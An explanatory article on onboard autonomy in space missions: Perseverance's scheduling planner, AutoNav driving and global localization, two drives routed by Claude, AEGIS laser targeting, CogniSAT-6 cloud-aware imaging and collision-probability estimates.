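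Once the schedule is running, a second program, the plan controller, checks it about once a second. It can start an activity early if the rover is idle, or delay one if the previous activity is still running or a motor is still too cold. These small changes don't require a new schedule. If a delay becomes too long, the controller cancels the start and the planner builds a new schedule from the rover's current state. The planner also runs when a new plan begins, when the rover wakes up, when an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than expected, and at regular intervals while the rover is awake. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, report between 5 and 55 runs per sol, averaging about 16.

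In this example, which uses invented numbers, a rover has to drive and then take photographs. It can also record an optional 30-minute movie of the sky at any time between 12:00 and 14:00. The battery must stay at or above 40 percent. At 10:30 the motors are warm and the battery is at 71 percent. Driving uses 10 percentage points per hour, taking photographs or recording a movie uses 8, and waiting awake uses 6.

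The team expects the drive to last until 13:00, which would leave the battery at 71 − 2.5 × 10 = 46 percent. Half an hour of photographs would lower it to 42 percent, and the movie would then lower it to 38 percent, so the planner leaves the movie out. But the rover reaches its destination at 12:00, an hour early, with the battery at 71 − 1.5 × 10 = 56 percent. The early finish triggers a new schedule, which includes the movie. The table compares the result with a fixed schedule.

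| | Fixed schedule | Onboard planner |
|---|---|---|
| Drive ends | 12:00, battery at 56% | 12:00, battery at 56% |
| Rover waits awake | Until 13:00, battery at 50% | No wait |
| Photographs | 13:00–13:30, battery at 46% | 12:00–12:30, battery at 52% |
| Optional movie | Not recorded | 12:30–13:00, battery at 48% |
| Rover goes to sleep | 13:30 | 13:00 |

The rover with the planner records the movie, goes to sleep half an hour earlier and still has more charge left, because it did not spend an hour waiting. Something similar has happened on Mars, where a movie meant to catch dust devils once ran two hours early, at a time of day when the scientists were more likely to see one.

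### Keeping the calculation short

The planner shares a 133-megahertz processor with about 90 other tasks, some of which keep the rover safe. Its designers wanted each run to take less than 30 seconds, with a hard limit of 60 seconds. To meet these limits, they ruled out backtracking, in which a scheduler undoes earlier choices and tries others. Twenty activities can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and a scheduler that backtracks may have to try a great many of them.

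Without backtracking, the designers could calculate how the work grows. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, gives a formula from an early version of the design. For n activities and p preheats, its fastest-growing term is

(8 + 2 × (64 + 192p + 192p² + 64p³)) n³ = (8 + 128(1 + p)³) n³.

Doubling the number of activities therefore multiplies the n³ term by eight. Heating also adds computation, since going from no preheats to one raises the coefficient of n³ from 136 to 1,032. This is why the planner considers only part of the list at a time.

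The designers also proved that every run ends. Each part of the program works through a limited amount of input, such as a fixed number of activities or time blocks, so no part can go on forever. The exception in the early design was the step that calculated when a preheat had to begin. It used root-finding, a method that guesses repeatedly until it gets close enough to the answer. The designers replaced this with a table of preheat times that the program reads backward, which always takes the same short time. The proof covers only whether the program stops, so the quality of its schedules still had to be tested.

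Gaines (2025) reports in *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* that the planner took an average of 6 seconds per run in its first year on Mars. If it had a low processor priority, other tasks would keep interrupting it and the new schedule would arrive late. The designers therefore gave it a higher priority than the software that navigates during a drive, but limited how often it can run so that it would not delay driving too much.

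The team gave up several features because they were not worth the effort of testing. One was a model that predicted how long each run of the planner would take. While the planner calculates, it must leave alone any activities that are about to start, or their start times might pass before the new schedule is ready. This protected period has to allow for slow runs, so it is usually longer than necessary. The model would have let the planner shorten the period when it had little to do. The team built the model and it worked, but they decided that the gain did not justify the extra code and testing. The version on Mars uses a fixed period, and the plan controller recovers some of the lost time by starting activities early.

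The software has other features that the mission has never switched on. One would let the planner choose between a larger and a smaller version of the same activity, depending on the energy available. Another would keep an activity going until time or energy ran out. Waldram (2025) says in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* that the reasons varied, but that in each case the benefit to operations did not outweigh the effort of testing and preparing the feature.

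The planner also has limited authority over the rest of the rover. It can't change the times reserved for communication. It starts the same kind of command sequences that the team used before, rather than moving the wheels or arm directly. Its sleep requests go through the same checks as requests from Earth. Fault protection still runs, with extra monitors for battery charge and planning errors. Because of these limits, a bad schedule is much more likely to lose an observation than to damage the rover.

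### Testing it on Earth and on Mars

Engineers can simulate the one intended outcome of a fixed plan before they send it, but a flexible plan can turn out in a huge number of ways, because every early finish, failure or cold morning may lead to a different schedule. Teams on two earlier missions in Earth orbit had tested their planners mainly by running whole scenarios with varied conditions. Reich and Chien argue that this was not enough for Perseverance, which is more complex and works in a less predictable environment. JPL therefore concentrated on functional tests, each targeting one ability of the software.

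Parjan and Gaines tested a chain of five activities. The third could run only if the first had succeeded and the second had finished. The fourth required the third to have either finished or been dropped from the schedule, and the fifth depended on the fourth in the same way. A test engineer deliberately made the first activity fail. The planner dropped the third activity, as it should, and still ran the last two. The team chose this pattern because it planned to organize real drives the same way, and a single failure should not cancel the rest of the day.

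For the first release, the team ran 32 groups of such tests, covering 154 requirements, and found and resolved 57 anomalies. Several of the most serious involved heating, which Gaines calls by far the most complicated part of the planner. For instance, the rover can heat some parts while it sleeps, and another unit then takes over control of the heaters from the main computer. Engineers fixed some anomalies in the software and dealt with others by adding a rule for operators. By February 2025, the totals had reached 35 groups of tests and 59 problem reports.

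The delay after landing helped with testing, because most of the tests took place in 2022, when the team already had hundreds of real plans from Mars. The team converted plans from sols 100 to 600 into the new format and reran them in simulation with the planner in control. For the fast drives of sols 385 to 410, the team could compare how far the rover would have gone with and without the planner. It had also intended to run Monte Carlo tests, which repeat a simulation many times with random variations, but dropped them because it had real data. Reich and Chien say such tests would have been critical if the planner had been in use from landing.

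Most tests ran in a software simulation six to eight times faster than real time. When the team needed the real flight computer, it used a laboratory version without motors. For the most realistic tests, it used a nearly identical rover on Earth. In November 2022, that rover made the first drive with the planner in control.

The team then tested the planner three times on Mars between May and July 2023. In the first trial, it controlled Perseverance for about half an hour and scheduled only dummy activities that moved nothing. It had to start some early and others late, and stop any that ran too long. The second trial also used dummy activities, but added communication periods, sleeping, waking and heating. In the third, the planner ran the rover for a whole sol with real science and engineering work. All three trials succeeded. However, the team had prepared the plans well in advance, so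 the trials tested the software more than the daily routine.

To test the routine, the team held a rehearsal in August 2023 with normal staffing and deadlines. The team made a plan, ran it on the rover on Earth and used the results to plan the next sol. The rehearsal fully met every goal except continuing to heat properly during the handover from one plan to the next, which it met in part. By then, more than 150 people had taken a seven-session course on the new system.

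The team also agreed in advance on reasons to go back to the old method, including planning shifts that kept running over eight hours, gaps in command checking, and almost any strange heating behavior. It then introduced the planner in two stages. At first the activities had to stay in the same order, so the planner could mainly close the gaps between them and let the rover sleep earlier. Later it could also reorder activities and add optional ones. By May 2024 the ground tools had all the features the mission wanted.

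The engineers first considered simulating many possible versions of each day before approving a plan, but they now simulate only the most likely one. Hazelrig and colleagues argue that this is generally enough because the rover's days vary less than they could in theory. For example, most of its cameras work only in daylight, and several instruments share a mast or arm, so they can't all run at once.

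### Two years in charge of the rover

By September 25, 2025, the planner had run 384 plans covering 656 sols, according to Chien. In that time the rover had carried out 11,864 activities, driven 17.4 kilometers and collected eight rock cores. By December 2025 the planner had passed 400 plans and 700 sols, according to a talk also called *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026).

No anomaly has forced the team to return to the old method. The team still uses it after the rover has gone into safe mode and during software updates, and also used it for about three weeks in November 2023, when the Sun was between Earth and Mars, so it has to maintain both methods. A clean record of this length is good evidence that the new method is reliable on ordinary days, but it can't rule out a rare serious failure.

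In the planner's first year, the team filed five reports about flaws in the onboard software, and the rover lost some activity in two of those cases. In one, the planner failed to schedule an activity, partly because of a software flaw. In the other, the team started a plan in an unusual way, through a relay orbiter, and the software rejected the whole file. Waldram's much broader count, which includes problems with the new ground tools and procedures, is 25 of the 159 anomaly reports that the mission filed between October 2023 and March 2025. Each time, the team was able to use the planner again in the next planning cycle.

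Heating can still cause the planner to drop an activity. If the activity has a narrow range of start times and the morning is colder than expected, the longer preheat can push the start past the deadline. The ground software now adds an artificial activity 20 minutes before any heated activity with less than 15 minutes of slack, so that the rover wakes up and starts heating sooner. This uses energy that the planner was supposed to save, but it protects the observation.

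The energy savings were clear within weeks. In October 2023, the rover twice failed to collect a sample, on sols 942 and 947. Under the old method, it would have stayed awake for the rest of the time set aside for sampling. The planner shut it down after each failure, which saved about 1,000 watt-hours, or nearly 40 percent of the battery's charge. The rover could then try again on the next sol instead of spending it recharging. These savings will matter more as the nuclear generator's output declines.

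But the mission can't use all the energy it saves. In the first months, about 20 percent of the savings went to waste because the battery was already full. The forecasts on the ground are also still too cautious, so planners leave out activities the rover would have had enough energy for. Hazelrig and colleagues say the mission uses three different models of the rover's power and had not reconciled them by March 2025.

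Drives have become longer because they can start as soon as the earlier work is done. Moffi and colleagues report that this had added nearly 800 meters of driving by December 2024, with up to 75 meters added to a single drive. The rover had driven 13 kilometers under the planner by the end of January 2025, so the extra distance is about 6 percent of the total. The planner decides only when a drive can start and how long it may last, while separate software steers the rover.

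Some measurements have also improved. SHERLOC, an instrument that studies the minerals and organic compounds in rocks, works best within a narrow range of temperatures. The old plans often heated it for too long, whereas the planner can start observing as soon as it is ready. The planner was in control in July 2024, when Perseverance drilled into a rock called Cheyava Falls and collected a sample that may preserve signs of ancient microbial life. The planner can therefore handle an important sampling day, but the rover might well have collected the same sample under a fixed schedule.

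Optional activities give a more direct measure of the extra science. Chien describes an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, starting at sol 1319 in November 2024. The rover completed 96 percent of its optional activities, which added about 7.7 percent to the number of regular ones. The 96 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because the ground forecast doesn't count optional activities against the energy budget. Operators can therefore label an activity optional to get it past a forecast they know is too cautious. The high completion rate suggests that many of these activities would have fitted into the regular plan with a better forecast. However, the 7.7 percent leaves out the sols the mission saves by recharging less often, which Chien considers more valuable.

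In October 2026, Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover's productivity* (2026) reported a higher figure, from a paper that found the planner raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10 percent. The magazine's summary doesn't define productivity, which could mean the number of observations, the sols needed to finish a campaign or something else. The figure therefore can't be compared directly with Chien's 7.7 percent. A day later, three members of the planner's team wrote in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) that the rover's idle time had fallen significantly.

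Nearly all of this evidence comes from JPL, which built the planner and operates the rover, and much of it comes from talks by the engineers responsible. This is a small concern for the counts of plans, sols and activities, which come from mission records, but a larger one for the gains, because someone has to estimate what the rover would have done without the planner. JPL never alternated between using and not using the planner on similar days, and the terrain, season and scientific goals all changed after October 2023. The estimated gains in driving and optional activities, 6 to 8 percent, are close to the 7 percent that mission planners had predicted, although each figure measures something different. A gain of that size is believable for software that mostly removes waiting time, but the case for 10 percent or more depends on how the paper defined productivity.

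## How does a rover drive itself, and what did a language model add?

AutoNav, a program separate from the Onboard Planner, steers Perseverance. Drivers at JPL choose the destination and mark out a route, and AutoNav finds a path along it that avoids rocks the drivers may never have seen. For two drives in December 2025, the team gave part of the drivers' work to a language model, while AutoNav still steered the rover.

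### From a map on Earth to the wheels on Mars

Planning a long drive starts with pictures from orbit. The drivers mark a series of waypoints that the rover must reach in order, usually no more than 100 meters apart. They also draw keep-in zones, where the rover may drive, and keep-out zones around suspected hazards, according to *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*, by Verma, Maimone and colleagues. Each pixel in the sharpest orbital images covers about 25 centimeters, so a rock large enough to block the rover may be only a pixel or two wide. AutoNav has to find such rocks during the drive.

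It does this with pairs of cameras. Each pair photographs the same ground from two slightly different positions, and a nearby rock shifts more between the two images than a distant one. Software turns the shift into a distance:

distance = f × b ÷ d,

where b is the gap between the cameras, d the shift in pixels and f the focal length, also in pixels. If b is 0.4 meters and f is 2,000 pixels (invented values), a rock that shifts by 80 pixels is 10 meters away. An error of one pixel changes that answer by about 13 centimeters. A rock 40 meters away shifts by only 20 pixels, and there the same error changes the answer by about 2 meters. The resulting map is therefore much better close to the rover, and AutoNav has to keep extending it as the rover moves.

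AutoNav then ranks possible paths across the map by how quickly and easily they lead toward the next waypoint, and runs a slower safety check on the most promising ones until one passes. The check has to allow for slipping, because a rover that sets out to drive 1 meter through sand may stop short or slide to one side. For each wheel, AutoNav calculates a box covering everywhere the wheel could end up and bases the check on the worst ground inside the box.

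Suppose the rover's belly is 60 centimeters above level ground and the path crosses a rock 35 centimeters high (these numbers are also invented). That leaves 25 centimeters of clearance, and AutoNav requires 20. But if the boxes contain hollows 6 centimeters deep, the wheels might drop into them and reduce the clearance to 19 centimeters, so AutoNav rejects the path. In looser sand, the boxes are bigger and more likely to contain a hollow.

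Earlier rovers had to pause for these calculations before each stretch of driving, as Steven Lee, the project manager for NASA's two active Mars rovers, explains in Geo News' *Nasa's Perseverance rover breaks record for off-planet driving on Mars* (2026). Perseverance has a second computer that processes the images in milliseconds, so AutoNav can work out the next stretch while the rover is still moving. *Roving on the Edge*, by Maimone, Verma and colleagues, reports that the rover averages about 93 meters an hour when it steers around obstacles and 82 when it follows a path sent from Earth, so the team loses no time by letting AutoNav drive.

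During the drive, other software watches for trouble. It compares the rover's tilt with a fixed limit eight times a second. It also measures how much the wheels are slipping, using a technique called visual odometry. The rover photographs the ground, drives a short way and photographs it again. The software picks out distinctive points, such as the corners of rocks, and finds them in the second image. From how far they have shifted, it calculates how far the rover has really moved. The slip is then

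slip = 1 − (measured distance ÷ distance the wheels should have covered).

If the wheels turned far enough to cover 1 meter and the rover moved 0.4 meters, the slip is 60 percent.

The rover stops and waits for a new plan if it tilts or slips too much, or if AutoNav can't find an acceptable path. The team regards most pathfinding stops as normal, because they mean the rover has avoided an obstacle nobody knew about.

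### How much of the driving is autonomous?

On October 11, 2026, Perseverance broke the record for the greatest total distance driven on another world. Its total reached 45.22 kilometers, passing the 45.16 kilometers of NASA's Opportunity rover, according to Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*. Opportunity took almost 15 years and Perseverance about five and a half, although Opportunity ran on solar power and Perseverance has a nuclear generator. The record-breaking drive was an ordinary one of 91 meters, according to NASA's *Perseverance Navcam Image Marks Record Drive*.

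The longest drive in a single sol was 411.7 meters, on June 19, 2025, and AutoNav steered for 403 of them. The drive took about 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). The team contributed a good deal by having the rover start as soon as its motors were warm and by accounting for the slope of the ground to keep the Sun out of its cameras for as long as possible. Because of glare, the rover still has to park by mid-afternoon when it is heading toward the Sun.

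AutoNav has been most useful among boulders. In 2023, Perseverance crossed Snowdrift Peak, a boulder field about half a kilometer wide, in about a third of the time that earlier rovers would have needed, according to JPL. This is an estimate, since no other rover has driven there. Tyler Del Sesto, who worked on the software, said in Universe Today's *NASA's Perseverance Rover is Setting Records on Mars* that the crossing took six driving sols and would have taken Curiosity about 18.

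NASA and JPL often say that Perseverance has done about 90 percent of its driving autonomously. The comparable figure for Curiosity is about 6.2 percent, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026). But Maimone and colleagues also report that by December 2025 only 75 percent of the distance had been in the mode in which AutoNav steers around obstacles. The earlier paper by Verma and colleagues explains the gap, because it breaks down the driving up to September 2024 in more detail:

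| Driving mode | What the rover does with its map of the ground | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles | Picks its own path around hazards | 75% |
| Guarded | Follows the path from Earth, but stops before a hazard | 1% |
| Unguarded, with mapping | Makes a map, but follows the path from Earth regardless | 15% |
| Unguarded, visual odometry only | Makes no map, but measures its own motion | 8% |
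| Unguarded, no imaging | Makes no map and does not measure its motion with images | 1% |

JPL counts the first three rows as autonomous, which gives 91 percent. In the third row, however, the rover steers without using its own map, so the 75 percent figure better measures how often it chooses its own path. That is still far above Curiosity's share. All these shares are of the distance the team commanded, which was 42.3 kilometers by December 11, 2025. The rover's official total on that day was 39.96 kilometers, according to IFLScience. Wheel slip probably accounts for at least part of the difference.

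The share would be higher if AutoNav could handle every kind of terrain. In March 2024, Perseverance reached an area of rocks and slopes where AutoNav could no longer find a path. For two months, people had to plan every drive, and only as far as they could see was safe. Those 35 drives averaged 43 meters, compared with 130 meters for drives with AutoNav.

AutoNav's own settings were part of the problem. For example, it rejected any slope steeper than 16 degrees, a limit JPL had based on a test rover's worst results in pure sand. After running thousands of simulated drives, the team raised the limit to 20 degrees in April 2024 and 24 degrees in August. The rover still ends its drive if it reaches 25 degrees, so the margin between the two limits is now only 1 degree.

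After the second change, AutoNav stopped rejecting every path on the climb out of the crater, but the rover then began to slip. Four of five drives between sols 1251 and 1264 ended early because of slipping. The team now gives AutoNav different slip estimates for different areas and lets the rover continue at up to 80 percent slip where the ground is steep but otherwise harmless.

### When the ground has no features

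Visual odometry has worked 99.83 percent of the time on Perseverance, according to Maimone and colleagues. Of all its failures on the mission up to December 2025, 42 percent happened on 75 meters of ground that the rover crossed in late 2024. The ground there was so smooth and uniform that the software often couldn't find any points to track, and it failed 34 times.

These numbers imply about 34 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 81 failures in 42.3 kilometers. If the failures had been spread evenly, a stretch of 75 meters would have had

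81 × 75 ÷ 42,300 ≈ 0.14 failures.

The real number was more than 200 times as high. Visual odometry fails on featureless ground, and ground that is featureless at one spot is usually still featureless a meter farther on. The average success rate is therefore a poor guide to the next drive if the terrain is changing.

The first two drives across this ground stopped early. For the third, on December 3, 2024, the drivers accepted a risk that the software's standard rules did not allow. They switched off the usual protection and required visual odometry to succeed only once every 20 meters. They thought this was safe because the rover is designed to be able to free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 meters without moving forward, and because the ground had proved firm. Visual odometry kept failing for the first 26 meters, until the rover reached ground with more visible features.

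Ingenuity, the small helicopter that Perseverance carried to Mars, had the same problem in the air. Its navigation software tracked features on the ground with a downward-facing camera and calculated the helicopter's speed from how they moved across the images. Ingenuity completed 72 flights over three years, according to Universe Today's *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy*. On the last one, in January 2024, it flew over smooth sand ripples, and about 20 seconds after takeoff the software could no longer find enough features to track.

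Investigators from JPL and AeroVironment, a company that helped build the helicopter, later concluded that it had come down while moving sideways too fast. In their most likely scenario, it hit the slope of a ripple and tipped so abruptly that its rotor blades snapped. When visual odometry fails, the rover can stop and the mission loses part of a day, but a helicopter still has to land, and it needs to know its speed to land safely.

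### How the rover finds its place on the map

Even when visual odometry works, each measurement is slightly off, and the errors add up over a drive. Mars has no GPS to correct them. Drivers mark keep-in and keep-out zones on an orbital map, so any error in the rover's estimated position on that map also affects where it places the zones around it. AutoNav compensates by enlarging the keep-out zones and shrinking the keep-in zones as the uncertainty in its position grows.

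If uncertainty about the rover's position grows by 2 meters for every 100 meters of driving, then after 400 meters the rover could be 8 meters to either side of its estimated position. In a safe corridor 20 meters wide, AutoNav would take 8 meters off each side and have 4 meters left. After 500 meters nothing would be left, and the rover would stop even if the ground ahead were safe. Someone on Earth would then have to match its photographs to the map by hand. Perseverance's longest autonomous drive under these conditions covered 699.9 meters over three days.

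JPL has now automated the matching with a method called global localization. The rover photographs its surroundings, and software converts the pictures into an overhead view and finds the best match on the orbital map. This takes about two minutes and locates the rover to within 25 centimeters, according to Universe Today. Verma and colleagues had earlier described a goal of bringing the uncertainty back down to 1 or 2 meters. Either accuracy would be enough to reopen the corridor in the example.

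The calculation would take hours on the rover's main computers, so JPL runs it on a processor more than 20 times as fast, a commercial Snapdragon that the rover carried for communicating with Ingenuity. But this processor has no protection against radiation, and its memory can't correct its own errors.

The engineers first noticed a problem when repeated runs on the same data gave positions that differed by less than a millimeter. The differences were far too small to matter for driving, but the results should have been identical. A memory test then found at least 46 faulty bits in 2 gigabytes. These bits sometimes change from 1 to 0 within seconds, more often when the processor is warm.

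The engineers blocked off the parts of the memory that contain known faulty bits and made the rover run the calculation more than once. The rover accepts a position only if two results agree to within set limits, normally 10 centimeters. The original design required an exact match, but the team relaxed this in case new faulty bits appeared during a run.

The rover first used the full system on February 2, 2026, after an autonomous drive of 159 meters. The first run failed because of a memory error, but the next two gave identical results, so the rover accepted the new position. On February 16 it needed only two runs, which also gave identical results. According to Maimone and colleagues, no NASA Mars rover had previously used a processor without radiation hardening in an onboard safety assessment.

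Repeating the calculation protects well against random memory errors, since two such errors are unlikely to shift the answer by the same amount. It can't catch a mistake that both runs share, such as matching the photographs to the wrong patch of similar-looking ground. Two successes on Mars are too few to show how often such mistakes happen.

### The drives that Claude planned

A rover that can correct its own position can drive a kilometer or more on a single plan. It still needs a route, which people have drawn by hand for every Mars rover since 1997. JPL tested whether a language model could take over some of this work, using Anthropic's Claude for the drives of December 8 and 10, 2025.

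The engineers gave Claude data and written experience from years of driving the rover. Claude planned the routes from HiRISE images and from elevation models, which show how steep the ground is. It identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, and built a path around the hazards from 10-meter segments. Then it criticized its own route and revised the waypoints. It wrote the result in Rover Markup Language, the format JPL uses for rover commands.

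JPL then ran the commands through its digital twin, a software simulation of this rover. The simulation checked more than 500,000 variables to confirm that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software and to predict the rover's path and the hazards it would meet. A simulation can only include hazards that are in its data, so human review was still necessary.

According to Anthropic, the rover's drivers made only minor changes to Claude's route. In a narrow corridor between sand ripples, they divided the route more precisely because photographs from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did. JPL says that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners and created the route without their input. Both statements need qualifying, since the drivers had at least some ground photographs that Claude lacked and used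 them to change its plan.

The drivers also planned the start of the second drive, on December 10. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* shows this short first stretch, which they set from the rover's own pictures of the ground ahead. Claude's waypoints marked the route from there, and AutoNav chose the exact path between them but could do so only inside the keep-in zones. The map shows the rover's actual track beside the one its wheels would have followed if it had kept strictly to Claude's waypoints. The team can also replay the drive in an animation to see why the rover took one path rather than another, according to JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars*.

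Perseverance drove 210 meters on the first day and 246 on the second. Both drives were well above the average of about 130 meters for earlier AutoNav drives, and a little over half the length of the longest. They are good evidence that a language model can draw a usable route from orbital images, but weaker evidence that its routes are safe, because AutoNav would have steered around many of the rocks that Claude missed, and the drivers corrected the plan before sending it. Sand is a more serious test than rocks because AutoNav relies mainly on the shape of the ground, and soft sand can look harmless in a height map. Sand ended the Spirit rover's travels in 2009, and the one correction to Claude's plan that Anthropic describes concerned sand.

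JPL mainly hopes to save time. Anthropic reports that JPL's engineers estimate planning with Claude will take half as long, but it gives no measurements to support the figure. To measure the saving, JPL would have to compare complete planning sessions with and without the model, including the time drivers spend checking and correcting its routes. Those checks could take up much of the time saved if every waypoint needs a careful look. The saving would be larger on routes of a kilometer or more, which have many more waypoints to draw.

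Planning drives with generative AI does not seem to have become routine. In *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World*, Vandi Verma, JPL's chief engineer for robotic operations, described the team in October 2026 as still exploring it (Verma, 2026). The distance record she was writing about came from AutoNav and years of work on its settings. Two drives planned by Claude contributed about 1 percent of the distance.

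A language model can also help with a route it didn't plan. In *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026), a conventional search program planned the route and a language model explained the results to scientists. The test case imitates NASA's VIPER, a rover for finding ice near the Moon's south pole. The simulated rover has 24 hours to drill at three sites, survey at least 190 meters of ground and reach an exit point. Drilling takes 5.5 hours per site, which leaves about 7.5 hours for everything else. The rover's speed depends on the direction of the Sun.

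The planner chooses three of 10 sites and simulates many trips at varying speeds. In one example, 99.5 percent of 200 simulated trips finished on time. A scientist can then ask the language model what would happen if the rover visited the sites in a different order. The model runs the planner again with that order and reports the result. In one case, the trip would have taken 24.45 hours, too long for the mission.

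With these tools and the mission's documents, 90.9 percent of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were faithful to the planner's output, compared with 26.7 percent when it had neither. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 65.3 percent. Another language model graded the answers in each case, and on a separate measure of task success the two models scored 47 and 53 percent. The model can't change the planner's decisions, so a wrong explanation would not by itself send a rover the wrong way, but it could persuade the scientists to approve a worse route.

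## Which observations and avoidance maneuvers are decided without an operator?

Some spacecraft choose what to observe or move to avoid other objects under rules that people set in advance, without an operator approving each decision. When a Mars rover finishes a drive among rocks that nobody on Earth has seen, hours of good light may pass before scientists can choose one to study. AEGIS, a program that JPL first used on the Opportunity rover in 2010, can choose one right away. In Earth orbit, a small satellite has pointed its camera at gaps in the clouds, and thousands of SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites move out of the way of other objects.

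### Picking rocks for a laser

Curiosity and Perseverance each carry a laser that vaporizes a tiny spot of rock from a distance, and an instrument that identifies the elements in the rock from the light this produces. The targets may be only centimeters wide, so scientists normally need a picture before they can aim. Without a picture, they can either leave the time after a drive unused or fire the laser in a preset direction without seeing the target.

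AEGIS starts with a stereo picture from the rover's navigation cameras. Its Rockster component finds sharp changes in brightness and joins these edges into closed outlines, which reduces millions of pixels to a short list of objects. AEGIS then measures each object's size, shape, brightness, orientation and distance, and removes any that it can't target safely, for instance because the instrument would point too close to the Sun. It ranks the rest against a profile the scientists have set. If they ask for large, pale rocks, a large pale rock 4 meters away ranks above a small one 3 meters away.

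AEGIS uses image-processing steps and scoring rules that people wrote, not a trained neural network. A full run takes 2.5 to 7.5 minutes on the rover's slow processor, depending mainly on how many targets AEGIS finds.

AEGIS can also correct the laser's aim when scientists have already picked a target. The mast that points the laser may be off by about 2 milliradians, or 6 millimeters at a distance of 3 meters, which is enough to miss a thin mineral vein. AEGIS takes about 95 seconds to find the vein in a close-up picture and adjust the aim.

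Francis, Estlin and colleagues (2017) found in *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* that AEGIS hit the scientists' top-choice material more than 93 percent of the time over 2.5 kilometers of Curiosity's driving into new terrain. They estimated that blind shots would have hit it about 24 percent of the time. Over a longer period, from sol 1343 to sol 2830, the figures were more than 86 percent for AEGIS and less than 20 percent for blind shots, according to JPL.

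Comparing AEGIS with blind shots is fair for the hours right after a drive, when the scientists have no picture. But the figures don't show that AEGIS chooses as well as a geologist, who might pick a rock for reasons that no profile of size and brightness can express. In 2016, scientists still chose most of Curiosity's laser targets, according to JPL's *Autonomous Selection of a Rover's Laser Target on Mars*. By May 11, 2026, AEGIS had chosen 596 targets in ten years of routine use on Curiosity, or about one every six sols.

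Perseverance's team has relied on AEGIS more heavily, at least at times. During one 83-sol campaign, the team used AEGIS in 45 of 48 plans, and in 35 of those AEGIS chose at least half of the laser targets. In another case, AEGIS measurements showed that the local rocks lacked the chemistry the scientists were looking for, so the rover moved on without spending time on a sample.

JPL also credits AEGIS with a 25 percent increase in Curiosity's laser measurements. The average rose from 255 to 311 shots per sol, an increase of 22 percent, and other changes to the mission may have contributed.

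### Looking ahead for clouds

Clouds can block a satellite's view of the ground up to two-thirds of the time, according to JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025). Many satellites photograph whatever is below them anyway, using storage and radio time on pictures of clouds. JPL's Dynamic Targeting checks for clouds before taking a picture.

JPL tested it from July 2025 on CogniSAT-6, a satellite the size of a briefcase that the British company Open Cosmos operates. The Irish company Ubotica supplied its camera system and AI processor. CogniSAT-6 has only one camera, so it tilts forward to photograph the ground ahead and then tilts back to photograph the ground below. From 500 kilometers up, a 45-degree tilt shows the ground about 500 kilometers ahead. At 7.5 kilometers per second, the satellite covers that distance in

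500 ÷ 7.5 ≈ 67 seconds.

*Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) gives the available time as 74 seconds for this angle and 90 seconds for a 50-degree tilt. Turning takes most of that time, so the satellite starts to tilt back while the processor is still analyzing the picture. The analysis has to finish within 6 seconds.

A neural network first marks which pixels show cloud. The software then averages the cloud along the direction of flight, which leaves one row of numbers from left to right. In an invented example, the row has ten columns that are 90, 80, 70, 30, 10, 0, 20, 60, 90 and 100 percent cloudy, and the final picture will be three columns wide. The fifth, sixth and seventh columns have the least cloud, at an average of 10 percent. The software then uses a table that the team calculated on the ground to find how far the satellite must roll sideways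 to photograph them.

Only the cloud detector is a learned system, and the choice of direction follows a fixed rule. The rule always selects the clearest strip, even if the whole scene is cloudy. JPL also describes an option for the satellite to cancel the picture and save the storage for another target.

The table also has to allow for the Earth's rotation. At the equator the ground moves at about 465 meters per second, so in 90 seconds it can shift by nearly 42 kilometers. Another problem appeared only in early tests in orbit. The camera reads out its color bands one after another, and at a 50-degree tilt they no longer lined up. This interfered with the first cloud detectors, so the team switched to one that uses a single black-and-white band.

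By August 29, 2025, the satellite had tested the method in flight eight times. The tests showed that it could look, analyze and aim in under 90 seconds without help from the ground. They are weaker evidence of the method's benefit, because Chien and colleagues don't report how many more clear pictures the satellite took than it would have by looking straight down.

Japan's GOSAT-2 satellite already avoids clouds this way in routine operations, using a separate camera to find them, according to *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025). CogniSAT-6 showed that a cheap satellite with one camera can do it too. But many satellites can't turn their sensors fast enough, according to *Real-Time Instrument Planning and Perception for Novel Measurements of Dynamic Phenomena* (2025).

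### From uncertain positions to a probability

A mistake by AEGIS or CogniSAT-6 wastes only a laser shot or a picture, but a satellite that fails to avoid a collision can be destroyed, and its debris threatens other satellites at that altitude. The owners may also dispute who is liable. NASA estimates that there are about 50,000 objects in orbit large enough to track and some 100 million pieces about a millimeter across. Even a small piece can disable a satellite, leaving it unable to avoid other collisions.

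An unnecessary maneuver, by contrast, uses only a little fuel and may briefly interrupt service. AEGIS is useful even if it is wrong one time in ten, but a collision-avoidance system has to act on warnings that are almost certainly false alarms.

Tracking stations can't say exactly where two satellites will be when they pass. They predict a position for each and estimate how far off the prediction may be. If this uncertainty is the same in every direction across the line of approach, and much larger than the satellites themselves, the probability of a collision is roughly

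P ≈ (R² ÷ 2σ²) × e^(−d² ÷ 2σ²),

where d is the predicted distance at closest approach, R the combined radius of the two objects and σ the combined uncertainty in their positions. Take two objects with a combined radius of 10 meters that should pass 500 meters apart (these are invented values). The usual rule in the industry is to maneuver if the probability is above 1 in 10,000. SpaceX uses 3 in 10 million.

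| Uncertainty (σ) | Probability of collision | Above 1 in 10,000? | Above 3 in 10 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | About 1 in 54 million | No | No |
| 200 m | About 1 in 18,000 | No | Yes |
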